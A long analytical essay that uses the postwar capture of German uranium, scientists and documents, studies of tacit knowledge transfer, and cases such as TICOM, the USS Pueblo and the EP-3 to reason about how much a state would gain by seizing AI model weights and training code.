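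The uranium mattered a great deal because in May 1945 the Soviet laboratory had only seven tons of uranium oxide. Two of its physicists, Yuli Khariton and Isaak Kikoin, went looking for more, and a bookkeeper at a Berlin factory pointed them to a building where someone had experimented with uranium. Company records there showed that a firm called Rohes had shipped several hundred tons, but not where. They had a Rohes manager arrested. He refused to say where the uranium was until military counter-intelligence had questioned him overnight, when he named a town called Neustadt. Germany had about twenty Neustadts, ten of them in the Soviet zone. The physicists found nothing in the first nine. In the last, Neustadt am Glewe, they found more than 100 tons in barrels in a leather tannery's warehouse.

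Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, reported in 1946 that the teams had brought back a total of 300 tons of uranium compounds. The first Soviet research reactor needed 46 tons of uranium and the first plutonium-producing reactor needed 150 tons, so the German stock could start both.

It is harder to say how much time this saved. Khariton said that Kurchatov put it at one year. Oleynikov concludes that German resources of all kinds saved up to five years, but he seems to be comparing the Soviet test of 1949 with an American estimate that the Soviet Union would need ten years, which may have been wrong. Kurchatov's estimate is second-hand, but it is the safer figure because he had to fuel the reactors.

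Alsos had taken more than three times as much uranium by weight as the Soviet teams. This ratio overstates the mission's success, because the Soviet Union did not need most of Germany's uranium, only about 200 tons. Whether seizing material stops a rival depends on how much is left and how much the rival needs, and for model weights a rival needs only one copy.

### The specialists who went east

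Riehl had moved to a village west of Berlin, hoping British or American troops would get there first. In mid-May two Soviet physicists in the uniforms of NKVD colonels found him with the help of one of his colleagues and asked him to come to Berlin for a few days of discussions, which, he wrote, "lasted for 10 years."

The Soviet authorities put Riehl in charge of making uranium metal at Elektrostal, near Moscow, where he fitted out an old munitions plant with German equipment. By mid-1946 the plant was producing a ton of pure metal a month. The CIA's *Contributions of German Scientists to the Soviet Atomic Energy Program* (1957) estimates that Riehl's group speeded up this step by six to twelve months. Not all of the group's methods came from Germany. Riehl found an improved way of purifying uranium with ether in the official American account of the Manhattan Project, which the United States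 published in August 1945 and he read in Russian.

Some of the others went willingly. Gustav Hertz, a Nobel laureate in physics, thought he could not compete with the Americans and did not want their charity. Manfred von Ardenne, who ran a private laboratory in Berlin, agreed in writing to continue his research in the Soviet Union. Ten minutes after he left for the airport, nearly 100 soldiers arrived to pack up his laboratory, and they filled about 750 boxes. The Moscow Times' *German Role in Developing Soviet Nuclear Program Revealed in Newly Released Documents* (2024) describes Beria's order of 15 May 1945 to move German equipment to a Soviet laboratory, which came within a week of the surrender.

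These people had left more than a year before the best-known deportation. Early one morning in October 1946 (Oleynikov says the 21st, though the usual date is the 22nd), soldiers surrounded houses across the Soviet zone, told the owners to pack, and put more than 2,500 specialists on trains. Most worked on rockets, but a group that had been designing a heavy-water plant at Leuna went too. The CIA counted about 400 scientists and technicians whom the NKVD had recruited for atomic work.

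| | Western Allies | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium | About 1,100 tons, mostly ore from Stassfurt | About 300 tons of oxide and other compounds |
| Papers | The Strasbourg letters and some 400 secret reports | The archive of Heisenberg's old institute in Berlin |
| People | Heisenberg, Hahn, Diebner and most of the senior physicists | Riehl, Hertz, Ardenne and about 400 others |
| Equipment | The Haigerloch reactor | Ardenne's laboratory and the Auergesellschaft's plant |

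Groves had thought Heisenberg worth ten divisions, but the German who probably contributed most to the Soviet bomb was Riehl, an industrial chemist who knew how to make clean uranium metal in quantity. None of the ten men whom the British later held at Farm Hall came from his company. *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, a CIA history by Lowenhaupt, lists both reactor theory and experience in producing and casting uranium metal among the things the Germans had learned by 1945. The Soviet Union could do its own theory. The people who keep a large training run going at an AI company may matter in the same way as Riehl, though this is a guess by analogy. They are mostly less famous than the people who write the papers, so a target list of well-known names would tend to miss them.

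The Germans helped the Soviet bomb program mainly by freeing Soviet scientists to concentrate on the weapon. According to the CIA, the Germans had no direct part in weapons work or in the reactors that made plutonium. Soviet groups worked on the same problems as the Germans in parallel and saw the Germans' data, but the Germans seldom if ever saw the Soviet data.

In the Soviet Union, Max Steenbeck, a Siemens physicist, and Gernot Zippe, whom the Soviet authorities had taken from a prisoner-of-war camp, developed a light centrifuge for enriching uranium (raising its share of uranium-235). Zippe returned to Germany in 1956 and patented a version of it. In 1960 the United States got Germany to classify its centrifuge research, but the design later reached Pakistan and Iraq.

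### Klaus Fuchs

While Pash was chasing German physicists across Europe, the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs was working at Los Alamos. Fuchs, a German-born physicist, had joined the British bomb project and moved to Los Alamos with it in 1944. He had also helped the British assess the German programme. In August 1942 he and Peierls surveyed the latest German papers and found little cause for alarm.

Plutonium gives off stray neutrons that can set off a bomb too early, so the Los Alamos design used explosives to crush the metal inward extremely fast, a method called implosion. Popp and colleagues think that making implosion work was the hardest problem the laboratory solved. According to Carnegie Corporation's (1995) summary of *Stalin and the Bomb*, the historian David Holloway credits Fuchs with passing on the key information about implosion. According to a review of the book, the device that the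 Soviet Union exploded on 29 August 1949 was Fuchs's design.

The Soviets had other sources besides Fuchs. By late 1942 Kurchatov had seen more than 200 intelligence reports on the American project, and Soviet agents later obtained blueprints of the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which enriched uranium by pumping it as a gas through porous membranes. Alsos could do nothing about these leaks because it was built to take things from Germans, and the most valuable secrets were in Allied laboratories, known to people whom Allied security officers had cleared.

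Still, the spies could not supply uranium. Peierls, reviewing Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books, noted that Kurchatov had the reports from Britain but very little uranium to work with. This is the best case for denial in this history, because once the design had leaked, the Allies could hold back only heavy, scarce material. If AI has an equivalent, it is probably chips, since they can't be copied from photographs and using stolen weights or methods takes many of them.

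### How little the Americans could use

Apart from uranium, the mission brought home records of work that the Americans had already surpassed. The last German reactor experiment contained about 1,400 kilograms of heavy water, while an American reactor that started up in May 1944 used about 6,300. German industry made roughly 13.7 tons of uranium metal during the war, and a single pilot reactor at Oak Ridge held 100 tons. The Germans had also tested centrifuges for enrichment and had chosen a design by the American physicist Jesse Beams of the University of Virginia. Beams studied their work after the war and judged that by its end they were still far behind where his own project stood in late 1943, when Groves cut off its support.

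An attacker who is ahead gains little from a weaker rival's technology. But in AI, a rival a few months behind may have found tricks that the leader missed, so a seizure might yield more than it did in 1945.

The research reports were eventually useful mainly to historians. The usual account is that the United States declassified them and returned them to Germany in 1971, but Popp and colleagues say that documents on the project stayed secret until the mid-1980s. The American historian Mark Walker studied the reports for his doctorate, and his first book on the German project was based on that research.

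### Farm Hall

From 3 July 1945 to 3 January 1946 the British held ten of the captured scientists at Farm Hall, near Cambridge. R. V. Jones, a British scientific intelligence officer, had suggested the house after hearing that an American general wanted to shoot Germany's nuclear physicists. He had microphones installed before the scientists arrived, and three days into their stay Diebner wondered aloud whether the house had any microphones.

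A team of eight recorded the conversations on metal discs, transcribed and translated about a tenth of what it heard, and destroyed the discs. The 24 resulting reports went to London and to Groves. Britain released them in February 1992.

The most revealing transcripts date from 6 August 1945, when the scientists heard about Hiroshima. Several did not believe the news. Heisenberg asked whether the announcement had used the word uranium and, when Hahn said no, replied that in that case it had nothing to do with atoms. Hahn told his colleagues, "If the Americans have an uranium bomb then you're all second-raters." Some were glad to have failed, but Gerlach and Diebner were dismayed. That night, Heisenberg's estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needs were hundreds of times too high, but about a week later he gave the others a lecture that came much closer to the right answer.

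Accounts differ on how well Heisenberg understood a bomb during the war. According to pro-physik, Goudsmit's 1947 book claimed that the German physicists had not grasped the difference between a bomb and a reactor, and had imagined a reactor running so fast that it exploded. Walker (2014), however, writes in *Eine Waffenschmiede* that Heisenberg and his colleagues worked on reactors and isotope separation knowing full well that these were two different paths to a bomb. Elsewhere, Walker has attributed Heisenberg's performance at Farm Hall to temporary confusion.

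Heisenberg's report of December 1939 partly supports both of them. He wrote correctly that only almost pure uranium-235 could explode, but his reason was that any remaining uranium-238 would absorb neutrons at one particular energy. Popp and de Klerk point out that the neutrons in a bomb are much too fast for that. Uranium-238 is useless in a bomb because it does not split readily enough. The simplest reading is that he knew what a bomb would be made of but had never worked out how one would behave. Popp and colleagues largely agree, and think that nobody in Germany did the calculation that Frisch and Peierls did in Birmingham in a few days, and that nobody in authority asked for it.

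The transcripts are good evidence for this, but they are translated extracts from conversations among men who had just had a shock and who at least once suspected that someone was listening. The discs are gone, so nobody can check the nine-tenths of the recordings that the extracts leave out.

### What the mission missed

The mission never found the last 49 tons of the Belgian ore, and it reached Berlin too late. When Goudsmit got to Heisenberg's old institute at the end of July, the Soviet team had already removed even the light switches. The team had overlooked some blocks of pressed uranium oxide and a few notebooks lying with the rubbish in the back yard.

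Most of the physicists who slipped away, such as Weizsäcker and Diebner, were in Allied hands by May, but others, including Robert Döpel and Heinz Pose, were not. Döpel had run reactor experiments with Heisenberg in Leipzig, and Bothe had listed him among the people working on uranium. By the summer of 1945 he was living near Moscow with Riehl's group. Pose, who had co-written the paper that Oppenheimer wondered about, went to the Soviet Union in February 1946 and took charge of a reactor laboratory there.

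A few writers think the mission missed a German nuclear weapon. The German historian Rainer Karlsch argued in *Hitlers Bombe* (2005), partly from documents in Moscow, that German scientists tested a small nuclear device in Thuringia in March 1945. The Rider Institute's *Forgotten Creators* (2024), a compilation of documents on German wartime science, makes the broader case that the nuclear work was larger, involved more scientists and got further than the standard account allows. Todd Rider, who compiled it, calls his evidence strongly suggestive but not conclusive, and warns that earlier books on his side vary a good deal in accuracy.

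Rider argues, in part, that Alsos looked in the wrong place. He says Hans Kammler, an SS general who ran many of Germany's secret weapons projects, also controlled the nuclear work by the end of the war. Rider's evidence includes the postwar interrogation of Wilhelm Voss, the head of the Skoda arms works, and the recollections of Heinrich Himmler's adjutant. If Rider is right, the university physicists whom Goudsmit questioned would not have known about all of the nuclear work. The Rider Institute points out that the US National Archives still keeps many Alsos papers from Goudsmit's files classified.

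Popp and colleagues reply mostly with physics and arithmetic. Enriching enough uranium for one bomb took two-thirds of the Manhattan Project's money and labour, an effort Germany could not have matched. A plutonium bomb needed a large working reactor, and Germany never had even a small one. They call the fusion weapons described in Karlsch's book impossible. Popp began this argument in 2016 with an article that mainly criticised how historians, including Walker, had read the sources. He took it further in *Why Hitler Did Not Have Atomic Bombs* (2021), which concentrates on a German army report of February 1942. The report's opening summary is full of hopes for a plutonium explosive, but its technical chapters, which earlier writers had neglected, contain no work on one.

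Walker's view falls between the two camps. He thinks the scientists did what they could with what they had, and that the Nazi state never made the industrial effort a bomb required. Popp and de Klerk think the scientists held back on purpose to avoid interesting the regime in a weapon. That claim about motives is much harder to prove than the absence of a bomb.

The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *Bad history meets bad journalism* (Nuclear Secrecy Blog, 2015), blames the confusion about how close Germany came to an atomic bomb on people politicising the subject since the 1940s. On 8 August 1945, American newspapers were already exaggerating Germany's progress. Continued secrecy can't help, because when an intelligence service finds nothing and then keeps its files closed, people can suppose that it found something or that it failed to look.

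The Soviet record is also evidence against a hidden German weapon. The Soviet teams had the Berlin archive, hundreds of German specialists and the power to interrogate anyone in their zone, and they still copied the American bomb. They took the possibility seriously, though. In May 1945 the physicist Georgy Flerov wrote to Kurchatov from Dresden about establishing "what was really tested there." He planned to look for artificial radioactivity with a Geiger counter and to question freed prisoners who might have seen something while hiding in the woods nearby. Oleynikov, who published the letters in English, found no document describing the results.

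## Studies of how technical know-how moves

The Soviet Union took uranium, papers, equipment and people out of Germany together, so its bomb programme doesn't show how much each helped on its own. Sociologists, historians and economists have studied cases in which a recipient had the documents without the people, or a few of the people without the documents. Their conclusions seem at first to conflict.

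### The laser nobody built from a paper

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, which other groups had failed to achieve. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins used it to study how a skill spreads, since a laser either works or doesn't. He interviewed staff at seven British laboratories that had built or were building one in the summer of 1971, and later at the five North American laboratories that had helped to pass the technique to Britain.

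Harry Collins found that nobody he interviewed had built a TEA laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited a laboratory with a working laser, telephoned it repeatedly, or exchanged staff with it. Four of the twelve transfers he mapped involved someone moving for a long stay. He heard of two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both failed.

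Some authors held things back on purpose. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article gives enough to show you have done the thing, but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it." But even the builders did not know which details mattered. One laboratory handed out equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A British group found such precision impossible and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Another British group filed the electrodes roughly to shape using templates, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

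Other details mattered a great deal but were not written down anywhere. Collins gives an example in Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*. Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the big, heavy capacitor on the bench, which would make the lead to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. Someone who had seen a working laser would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

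Collins chose a new, experimental field partly because tacit knowledge would be easy to see there, and he warns that the field is not typical of science. He studied about a dozen laboratories and does not claim that building from text is impossible. By the time he wrote, one published article included scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American group trying to follow it first telephoned its authors, and changed the electrode material after the call.

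His physicists also kept secrets while appearing open, by answering every question and volunteering nothing. They did this even with friendly visitors, so a captor should expect it from an unwilling scientist, and an interrogator without the technical skill would not know what to ask. Alsos reduced this problem by sending Goudsmit, a physicist.

One British laboratory tried and failed to build a laser, then bought a finished one, which it could use without knowing how to make it. Someone who steals model weights is in much the same position, with a working model but no proven ability to train the next one.

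### Bomb designers and their copyists

*Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) reprints a 1995 study by MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi on whether the world could lose the ability to make nuclear weapons if people stopped designing them. They drew on the history of Los Alamos, interviews with nearly fifty current and retired weapons laboratory staff, and what is known of other countries' programmes.

The designers described their work as a craft. By then they used computer programs of 100,000 to a million lines, but the programs only approximated the physics, so designers had to adjust them against real explosions and rely on experience where the programs fell short. They thought a prediction "pretty good" if the actual yield came within 25 per cent of it. A new designer with the right physics background needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One interviewee estimated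 that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. Another had tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook and failed.

MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that such skill can be lost. If nobody designed or built a weapon for, say, two generations, diagrams and instructions would survive, but a new team would have to reinvent much of the rest.

The interviewees had an obvious reason to say that judgement matters, because many of them opposed a ban on nuclear tests and the need for judgement is an argument against one. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, but answer that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of judgement either, and that the laboratories' computer specialists did not argue that the programs were enough, though they might have wanted to. A more serious limitation is that nearly all the interviewees had worked on sophisticated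 weapons designed close to the point of failure, and simpler bombs tolerate more error.

The history of copying is a better test because the recipients had different things to start from.

| Programme | What it had from elsewhere | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Fuchs's detailed diagram and description | Tested in 1949, four years after receiving them |
| Britain | More than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos | Tested in 1952, five years after starting |
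| Pakistan | Reportedly, a detailed Chinese design | Several years to master implosion |
| Iraq | Published science and a great deal of imported equipment | No bomb by 1991, after some fifteen years |

Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, said that Fuchs's information did little to reduce the number of experiments. When he asked for seventy people, an official asked why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number. He did learn from the documents which approach worked, so his team did not have to pursue as many in parallel as the Americans had.

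Britain's Los Alamos veterans wanted to help, and they could list the bomb's components and explain its principle. But none of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not corrode, because none of them had done that job. Los Alamos had a technical staff of about 3,000 by the end, and twenty people could not have covered all of its work. A state that recruited or captured twenty researchers from an AI developer would presumably have similar gaps in its knowledge.

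Iraq bought vacuum furnaces, high-speed cameras and a press suited to making explosive lenses, and it collected weapons-related computer programs. Inspectors who dismantled its nuclear programme after the 1991 Gulf War concluded that the programme's weak point was a shortage of skilled people. An Israeli air raid had also wrecked Iraq's reactor in 1981, so the shortage of skill was not the only constraint.

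All these durations depended on access to uranium as well as know-how. The Soviet laboratory had so little uranium in May 1945 that it could not have tested a bomb that year even if Fuchs had come to build it. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that they cannot separate the two effects using the historical record. Every country after the United States seems to have succeeded in its first test, which fits their argument badly. Reinvention was slow and expensive, but states with enough money and physicists managed it reliably.

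### Three billion pages

After the war the Allies tried to collect German know-how of nearly every kind, including watchmaking, forestry and toys. According to the historian Douglas O'Reagan's *Taking Nazi Technology* (2019), the American programme screened about 3 billion pages from German factories and research institutes. It processed tens of millions of them, roughly one in a hundred, into reports that it sold to American and foreign buyers. Britain sent hundreds of investigators.

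The Allies controlled Germany and could enter any factory and question anyone, but they repeatedly found that reports were not enough to take over a technology. They had to work for a sustained period with the Germans who used it. O'Reagan quotes Robert Oppenheimer, who told an interviewer in 1948 that information travels best when you "wrap it up in a person."

*Technological reparations in the aftermath of World War II*, a book review in Physics Today, reports that the French called their policy toward German technology "exploitation in place". They sent students to train in German institutes and had German experts visit French factories, which also let them keep an eye on the Germans. The Soviet Union did some of this too, and moved entire buildings east with their equipment and staff.

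This is good evidence of what the people running the programmes came to believe, but weaker evidence of what documents are worth, since nobody compared firms that bought the reports with similar firms that did not. O'Reagan also thinks governments today should worry less about leaked USB drives and more about building scientific and business ties across borders. That seems right for a report on watchmaking but doubtful for model weights, where the files are the product.

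### Confiscated patents

The best evidence that documents can be enough comes from the First World War. In 1917 and 1918 the US Congress passed laws that let the government first override and then confiscate enemy-owned patents. The government took over more than 4,500 chemical patents, most of them probably German, and from 1919 the Chemical Foundation licensed 727 of them to 326 American firms.

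Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, used the licensing of German patents to American firms as a natural experiment. They sorted nearly 130,000 American chemical patents from 1875 to 1939 into 7,248 narrow fields, of which 336 had received at least one licence, and compared the change in patenting by American inventors in those fields with the change in the others. All the fields had the same tariffs and the same improvements in chemical education, so those could not explain a difference. American patenting rose by about 20 per cent more in the licensed fields. As a check, they ran the same comparison for French inventors, who could not get the licences, and found no effect.

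The full gain from licensing appeared only eight or nine years after it began, a delay Moser and Voena attribute to American firms having to learn by making the products. They also found that the chemical company Du Pont's own licences raised its patenting roughly four times as much as licences to its competitors did, which fits the idea that firms learned much of the know-how through practice.

Their article also describes an episode like those in Collins's work. At a trial in 1923, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia tried and failed to make a gout drug from the confiscated German patents. The German firm BASF had left critical information out of its patent on the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen, and American companies took nearly ten years to reproduce the process.

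Moser and Voena counted patents, not factories or sales, and firms chose which patents to license. They tested whether that choice biased their estimate and think it made the estimate too low, if anything. The study is also hard to read as proof that documents transfer know-how, because patents are public. American chemists could have read these patents before the war, so the confiscation mainly gave firms permission to use what was in them. The study shows that a country with chemists, factories and a decade to work can build an industry from written descriptions once it is legally free to use them.

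Baten, Bianchi and Moser studied German patents and found 28 per cent more invention by German inventors in the fields where the Americans had licensed German patents away. This is an association, and the war had affected those fields in other ways. Still, the finding does not support the idea that taking a rival's documents will slow the rival down.

### Who can learn from documents

Differences in recipients and deadlines explain most of the disagreement. The physicists Collins studied wanted one particular device to work within months. The American chemical industry had years, and Moser and Voena counted any new inventions it produced. Collins also noticed that laboratories with more relevant experience needed fewer visits. Riehl's experience presumably explains why he could use the published American report so quickly.

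So a document seems to save a skilled team much of the search, because it shows which approach worked. The team still has to get the approach working by trial and error, which people who have already done it can shorten. An unskilled team gets little from the document. A strong AI company in a rival state would be in the position of the American chemists, or better, and could probably do a lot with stolen documents. A state with no AI industry would be closer to Iraq.

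### Code, and what it takes to run it

Training code is easier for a thief to use than the documents in these studies. A physicist working from an article about a laser had to guess where the capacitor went, whereas a computer runs code as written, including all the settings its author thought too trivial to mention. Someone who steals the full code, the settings and the data recipe therefore gets much of what the laser papers left out, without needing to understand why it works.

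Someone still has to keep the code running for weeks on a particular set of machines. *OPT*, a 2022 paper by Susan Zhang and colleagues at Meta, is one of the frankest accounts of this work. It describes training a model to roughly match GPT-3, which OpenAI had explained in a paper without releasing the weights. The team used 992 graphics chips, and hardware failures contributed to at least 35 manual restarts in two months. At times the training became unstable, and the team recovered by going back to an earlier saved copy and reducing the learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the weights.

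None of that is very mysterious, but somebody had to notice the problem, guess the cause and decide what to do while expensive machines stood idle. Zhang and colleagues published their logbook along with the code, so other teams could read about these decisions. That is a reason to doubt that experience of large runs is tacit in the strong sense that nobody can write it down. Much of it may be unwritten only because engineers are busy. But their team was experienced and well equipped, and current runs are far larger, so the episode is weak evidence of how a less capable group would cope today.

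AI researchers can also test their work more often than bomb designers, who rarely could because explosions were costly and politically awkward. Someone who steals a training method can try it on a small model in a day or so, see what breaks and try again. A capable thief should therefore be able to rebuild most of the missing judgement fairly quickly. The exception would be problems that appear only at full scale, where each attempt is expensive and engineers who have run big jobs would be most valuable.

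### Whether know-how is moving into the weights

In every case so far, the skill was in people and the product was separate. Unlike a laser, an AI model can help to build another of its kind, and developers now use models for this. Infobae reported in October 2026 that Anthropic said in a securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September.

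Research taste is more likely to be tacit than coding skill. It consists of choosing problems, deciding which experiments to run, and judging what the results mean. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured the last two of these abilities on eight new research tasks, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. Each attempt had 40 hours on a single high-end chip. The model under test could only propose experiments and interpret the results, while a second model, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. The 24 human experts worked under the same conditions, without AI help in designing experiments, and the study compared the model with the best human attempt at each task.

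The experts needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (range 1.15 to 4.37), and the model did it at about a thirtieth of the cost. Since December 2025, the best models' efficiency relative to the experts has doubled about every three months. The quality of the final result, ignoring computing time, has improved much more slowly and without accelerating.

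This suggests that whoever takes a model's weights now also takes some of the know-how that went into making it. The thief could use the model as something like a research assistant that doesn't need persuading, and run as many copies as the available chips allow. The model's skill also wouldn't fade through lack of practice, as MacKenzie and Spinardi feared skill in bomb design would. But this is an inference from a benchmark, and there are several reasons to be careful with it.

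Jaffe and Sherburn wrote their tasks from scratch, so no model could have seen the solutions before. The results are therefore evidence of general research skill, but they don't show whether a model can reproduce its developer's private methods. A thief who wanted the data recipe behind a particular model would still do better to steal it than to have a model try to recreate it.

The tasks were also deliberately easy to check, with quick feedback, and they ran on one chip. Large training runs give slower and more ambiguous feedback. Models do worse without a score to optimize. Anthropic built a test called *TASTE* from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, in which the model has to pick the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Human researchers agree with the preferred answers an estimated 77 per cent of the time. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, reached 60 per cent,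 where guessing would give 50. In a discussion of the test, one of its developers doubted that improving on one such benchmark would carry over easily to others.

A direct but expensive test would be to give one competent team a strong model's weights, another the developer's code and notes, and a third a few of the developer's engineers for six months, then see which team trains a comparable model first. Collins could make a similar comparison without setting up an experiment because a dozen laboratories happened to want the same cheap laser.

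Until someone does, it seems reasonable to treat weights as carrying part of the know-how, a part that quickly goes out of date. If the best models keep doubling in research efficiency every three months, a model stolen while it led the field would be half as efficient as the new leader three months later.

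## Copying and destroying secret data before capture: past cases and the arithmetic for model weights

The closest precedents for seizing model weights and training code are captures of information. Official reviews of three such captures are now public, and Israel has given its own account of a fourth. These cases raise the question of whether the owner knows what it has lost, which hardly came up with uranium.

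### Germany's codebreakers, 1945

In October 1944 Britain and the United States set up the Target Intelligence Committee (TICOM) to find the Germans who had been breaking Allied codes. The Army Security Agency's *European Axis Signal Intelligence in World War II, Volume 1* (1946), an official American history, lists four objectives for TICOM: to learn how much Allied traffic the Germans had read, to keep those results from third parties, to exploit German techniques before the Germans destroyed them, and to find anything that might help against Japan. In the terms used for Alsos, the first objective is assessment, the second is denial, and the last two are use.

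The first plan was for airborne troops to seize the main codebreaking centres around Berlin in one operation. Like Operation Harborage, it was never carried out. Bombing was already scattering the German agencies, and by February 1945 the planners had given up on Berlin. Instead they formed six teams to follow the armies and take over whatever they found. The teams captured only two major centres, the navy's and the Foreign Office's, more or less intact with most of their staff. The other agencies had lost or destroyed much of their equipment and records, and their people had gone home or disappeared into prisoner-of-war camps. The Army Security Agency's *European Axis Signal Intelligence in World War II, Volume 8* (1946) calls the whole effort a "partial success".

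The Germans smashed, sank or buried their secret equipment and records, and none of these methods was very reliable. *TICOM* (Rezabek, 2012), a history based on the declassified files, reports that an Allied team found smashed cipher teleprinters with their rotors missing at a communications centre in Kaufbeuren, then later found an intact one in an Austrian town. The armed forces' cipher agency had sunk its archive in a lake, the Schliersee, and divers recovered much of it. Near Rosenheim, prisoners who were anxious not to end up with the Russians dug up seven and a half tons of equipment they had buried and showed their captors how it intercepted Soviet teleprinter traffic.

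Hermann Göring's codebreaking agency, the Research Bureau, did better. Allied intelligence learned of it only when captured Foreign Office codebreakers mentioned it. The teams found its last headquarters, some administrative papers and a handful of staff, but never its main records or its machines. Alsos had a long target list because physicists publish papers and write to each other, which codebreakers don't do. A state's secret AI project might be as hard to put on a target list as a codebreaking agency.

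The teams brought back about 4,000 documents weighing five tons. The most valuable showed which Allied ciphers the Germans had broken. American cryptographers had not been certain which of their systems were safe. They learned that the Germans had never read the best American machines, but had read nearly all the traffic in the cipher that protected Atlantic convoys from the end of 1941 to the middle of 1943. The Allied navies had already replaced that cipher, but they could learn from the Germans how much it had given away. Intercepting a radio message leaves no trace that the sender can detect. A developer might likewise be certain that its weights had been copied only after seeing the thief's own files.

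Eisenhower's headquarters ordered the nearest signals unit to seal any codebreaking site, and authorised TICOM's experts to take "exclusive custody of the target". This gave them control of the building and its contents, but not sole possession of what Germany's codebreakers knew, because the Red Army had captured an entire German army signals intelligence regiment. The regiment had worked on the Eastern Front, so the Soviets presumably learned which of their codes the Germans had been reading.

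The Western Allies kept TICOM secret for decades, long after they had made Alsos public. The NSA, the American code-making and codebreaking agency, announced what it called its final transfer of TICOM records, more than 29,000 pages (NSA 2016). Unlike uranium, which is just as useful after everyone knows who has it, a broken code is useful only while its owner keeps using it, so the captor has a strong reason to hide the capture.

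### The USS Pueblo, 1968

On 23 January 1968 North Korea seized the USS Pueblo, a US Navy ship collecting signals intelligence off its coast, and held the crew for eleven months. The crew tried *emergency destruction*, the rapid destruction of secret material to keep it from an approaching enemy. NSA's *Cryptographic Damage Assessment*, which drew on interviews with the crew after their release, estimates that they had 30 to 45 minutes to destroy the cipher equipment.

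The crew of the USS Pueblo attacked the cipher machines with a sledgehammer and a fire axe. When the cipher room became too crowded to swing either, they used a chipping hammer to knock the components off the circuit boards. They left the pieces on the deck, and tore up some of the manuals but did not burn the remains. They started on the last machine after the North Koreans had boarded, and by then they couldn't find any of the tools. They threw most of its circuit boards against the wall but left the chassis undamaged, and a crewman thought the North Koreans could get that machine working again. According to Station HYPO's *The Cost of Capture* (2025), a secondary account, the crew made only about 5 per cent of the electronic gear unusable, and up to 80 per cent of the 539 classified items on board may have fallen into North Korean hands. The CIA also reported that divers had recovered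 equipment the crew threw overboard.

Losing the cipher machines was not supposed to expose American messages. A cipher machine scrambles a message according to a *key*, a secret setting that usually changes every day, and someone with the machine but not the key can't read the messages. The day after the capture, American units stopped using the main keys the ship had carried for January, and by 1 March the Navy had replaced those for later months.

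The Navy did not know that keys for November and December 1967 were still aboard. Regulations required the custodian to destroy each month's keys by the fifteenth of the next month. The Navy had mailed the ship a list of what to destroy, but the Post Office returned it undelivered. In January 1968 everyone in Washington assumed the custodian had destroyed the old keys anyway, so nobody reviewed the traffic sent under them. Officials learned otherwise only when the crew came home and told them. NSA's *Report on the Assessment of Cryptographic Damage* (1969) records that by then much of the broadcast traffic sent under those keys was gone from American files, so nobody could work out what an enemy might have learned from it.

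The North Koreans also had the crew. Skilled interrogators questioned the cipher technicians at length, which the NSA thought saved the North Koreans three to six months of analysis. It also thought the North Koreans could eventually have got the same information from the captured machines and manuals. That fits the studies of lasers and bombs, in which experienced people mostly saved time for skilled teams that could have succeeded without them.

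American officials disagreed about how bad the loss was. The NSA judged that losing the equipment posed no threat to future messages. DVIDS's *USS Pueblo Captured (23 JAN 1968)*, a page on a US military website, quotes another evaluation that called the probable loss of the machines' logic an intelligence coup "without parallel in modern history". The two evaluations partly concerned different harms. The NSA also worried that other countries would copy American cipher design and become harder to spy on, and North Korea did tighten its own communications.

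The designers had planned for the loss of the machines, but the NSA's figure of zero depended on the keys staying secret. The agency's 1969 report warned that knowledge of the machines would greatly help anyone who obtained keys by espionage. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, had begun selling keys to the Soviet Union in late 1967, and he and his accomplices continued until 1985.

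The CIA's *Lessons from USS Pueblo* counts more than 200 documents that the NSA has released since 2010 on the Pueblo and on a surveillance aircraft that North Korea shot down in 1969. The documents add a lot of detail but leave the basic story largely unchanged.

### The EP-3 on Hainan, 2001

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3, a propeller aircraft full of listening equipment, over the South China Sea. The EP-3 fell about 14,000 feet before the pilot regained full control. He landed on the Chinese island of Hainan 29 minutes after the collision, and the crew left the aircraft to Chinese soldiers about 26 minutes later. China released the crew after eleven days and later returned the plane in pieces.

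According to CBS News, the censored version of the Navy's investigation found no fault with the crew's performance and did not assess the damage. The U.S. Navy and NSA's *EP-3 Damage Assessment*, finished in the summer of 2001, was much blunter. It concluded that the crew had had time to throw out everything sensitive, and it blamed poor training for their failure to do so. The public learned about this second review only when The Intercept published *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* in 2017.

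Only one of the twenty-four crew members had ever taken part in a destruction drill in flight. The aircraft carried no shredder, and its fire axe was a dull hatchet about sixteen inches long. The crew hit the screens and controls in front of them, but the sturdier tuners and signal processors behind survived. Someone used the aluminium box that held the cipher keys as a hammer, and it burst open. The crew lost time picking up the keys, but eventually got the box out of the hatch with most of them inside.

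The most damage came from two portable computers. One was a laptop with signal analysis software, including source code and tutorials. The crew had stowed it intact in the galley because they expected to come down in the sea. Somebody had thrown the other computer on the floor. China returned both with their disks shattered. The reviewers had a laboratory repeat what the crew had done to the second computer, and the disk was undamaged. They concluded that China had copied the disks and then broken them.

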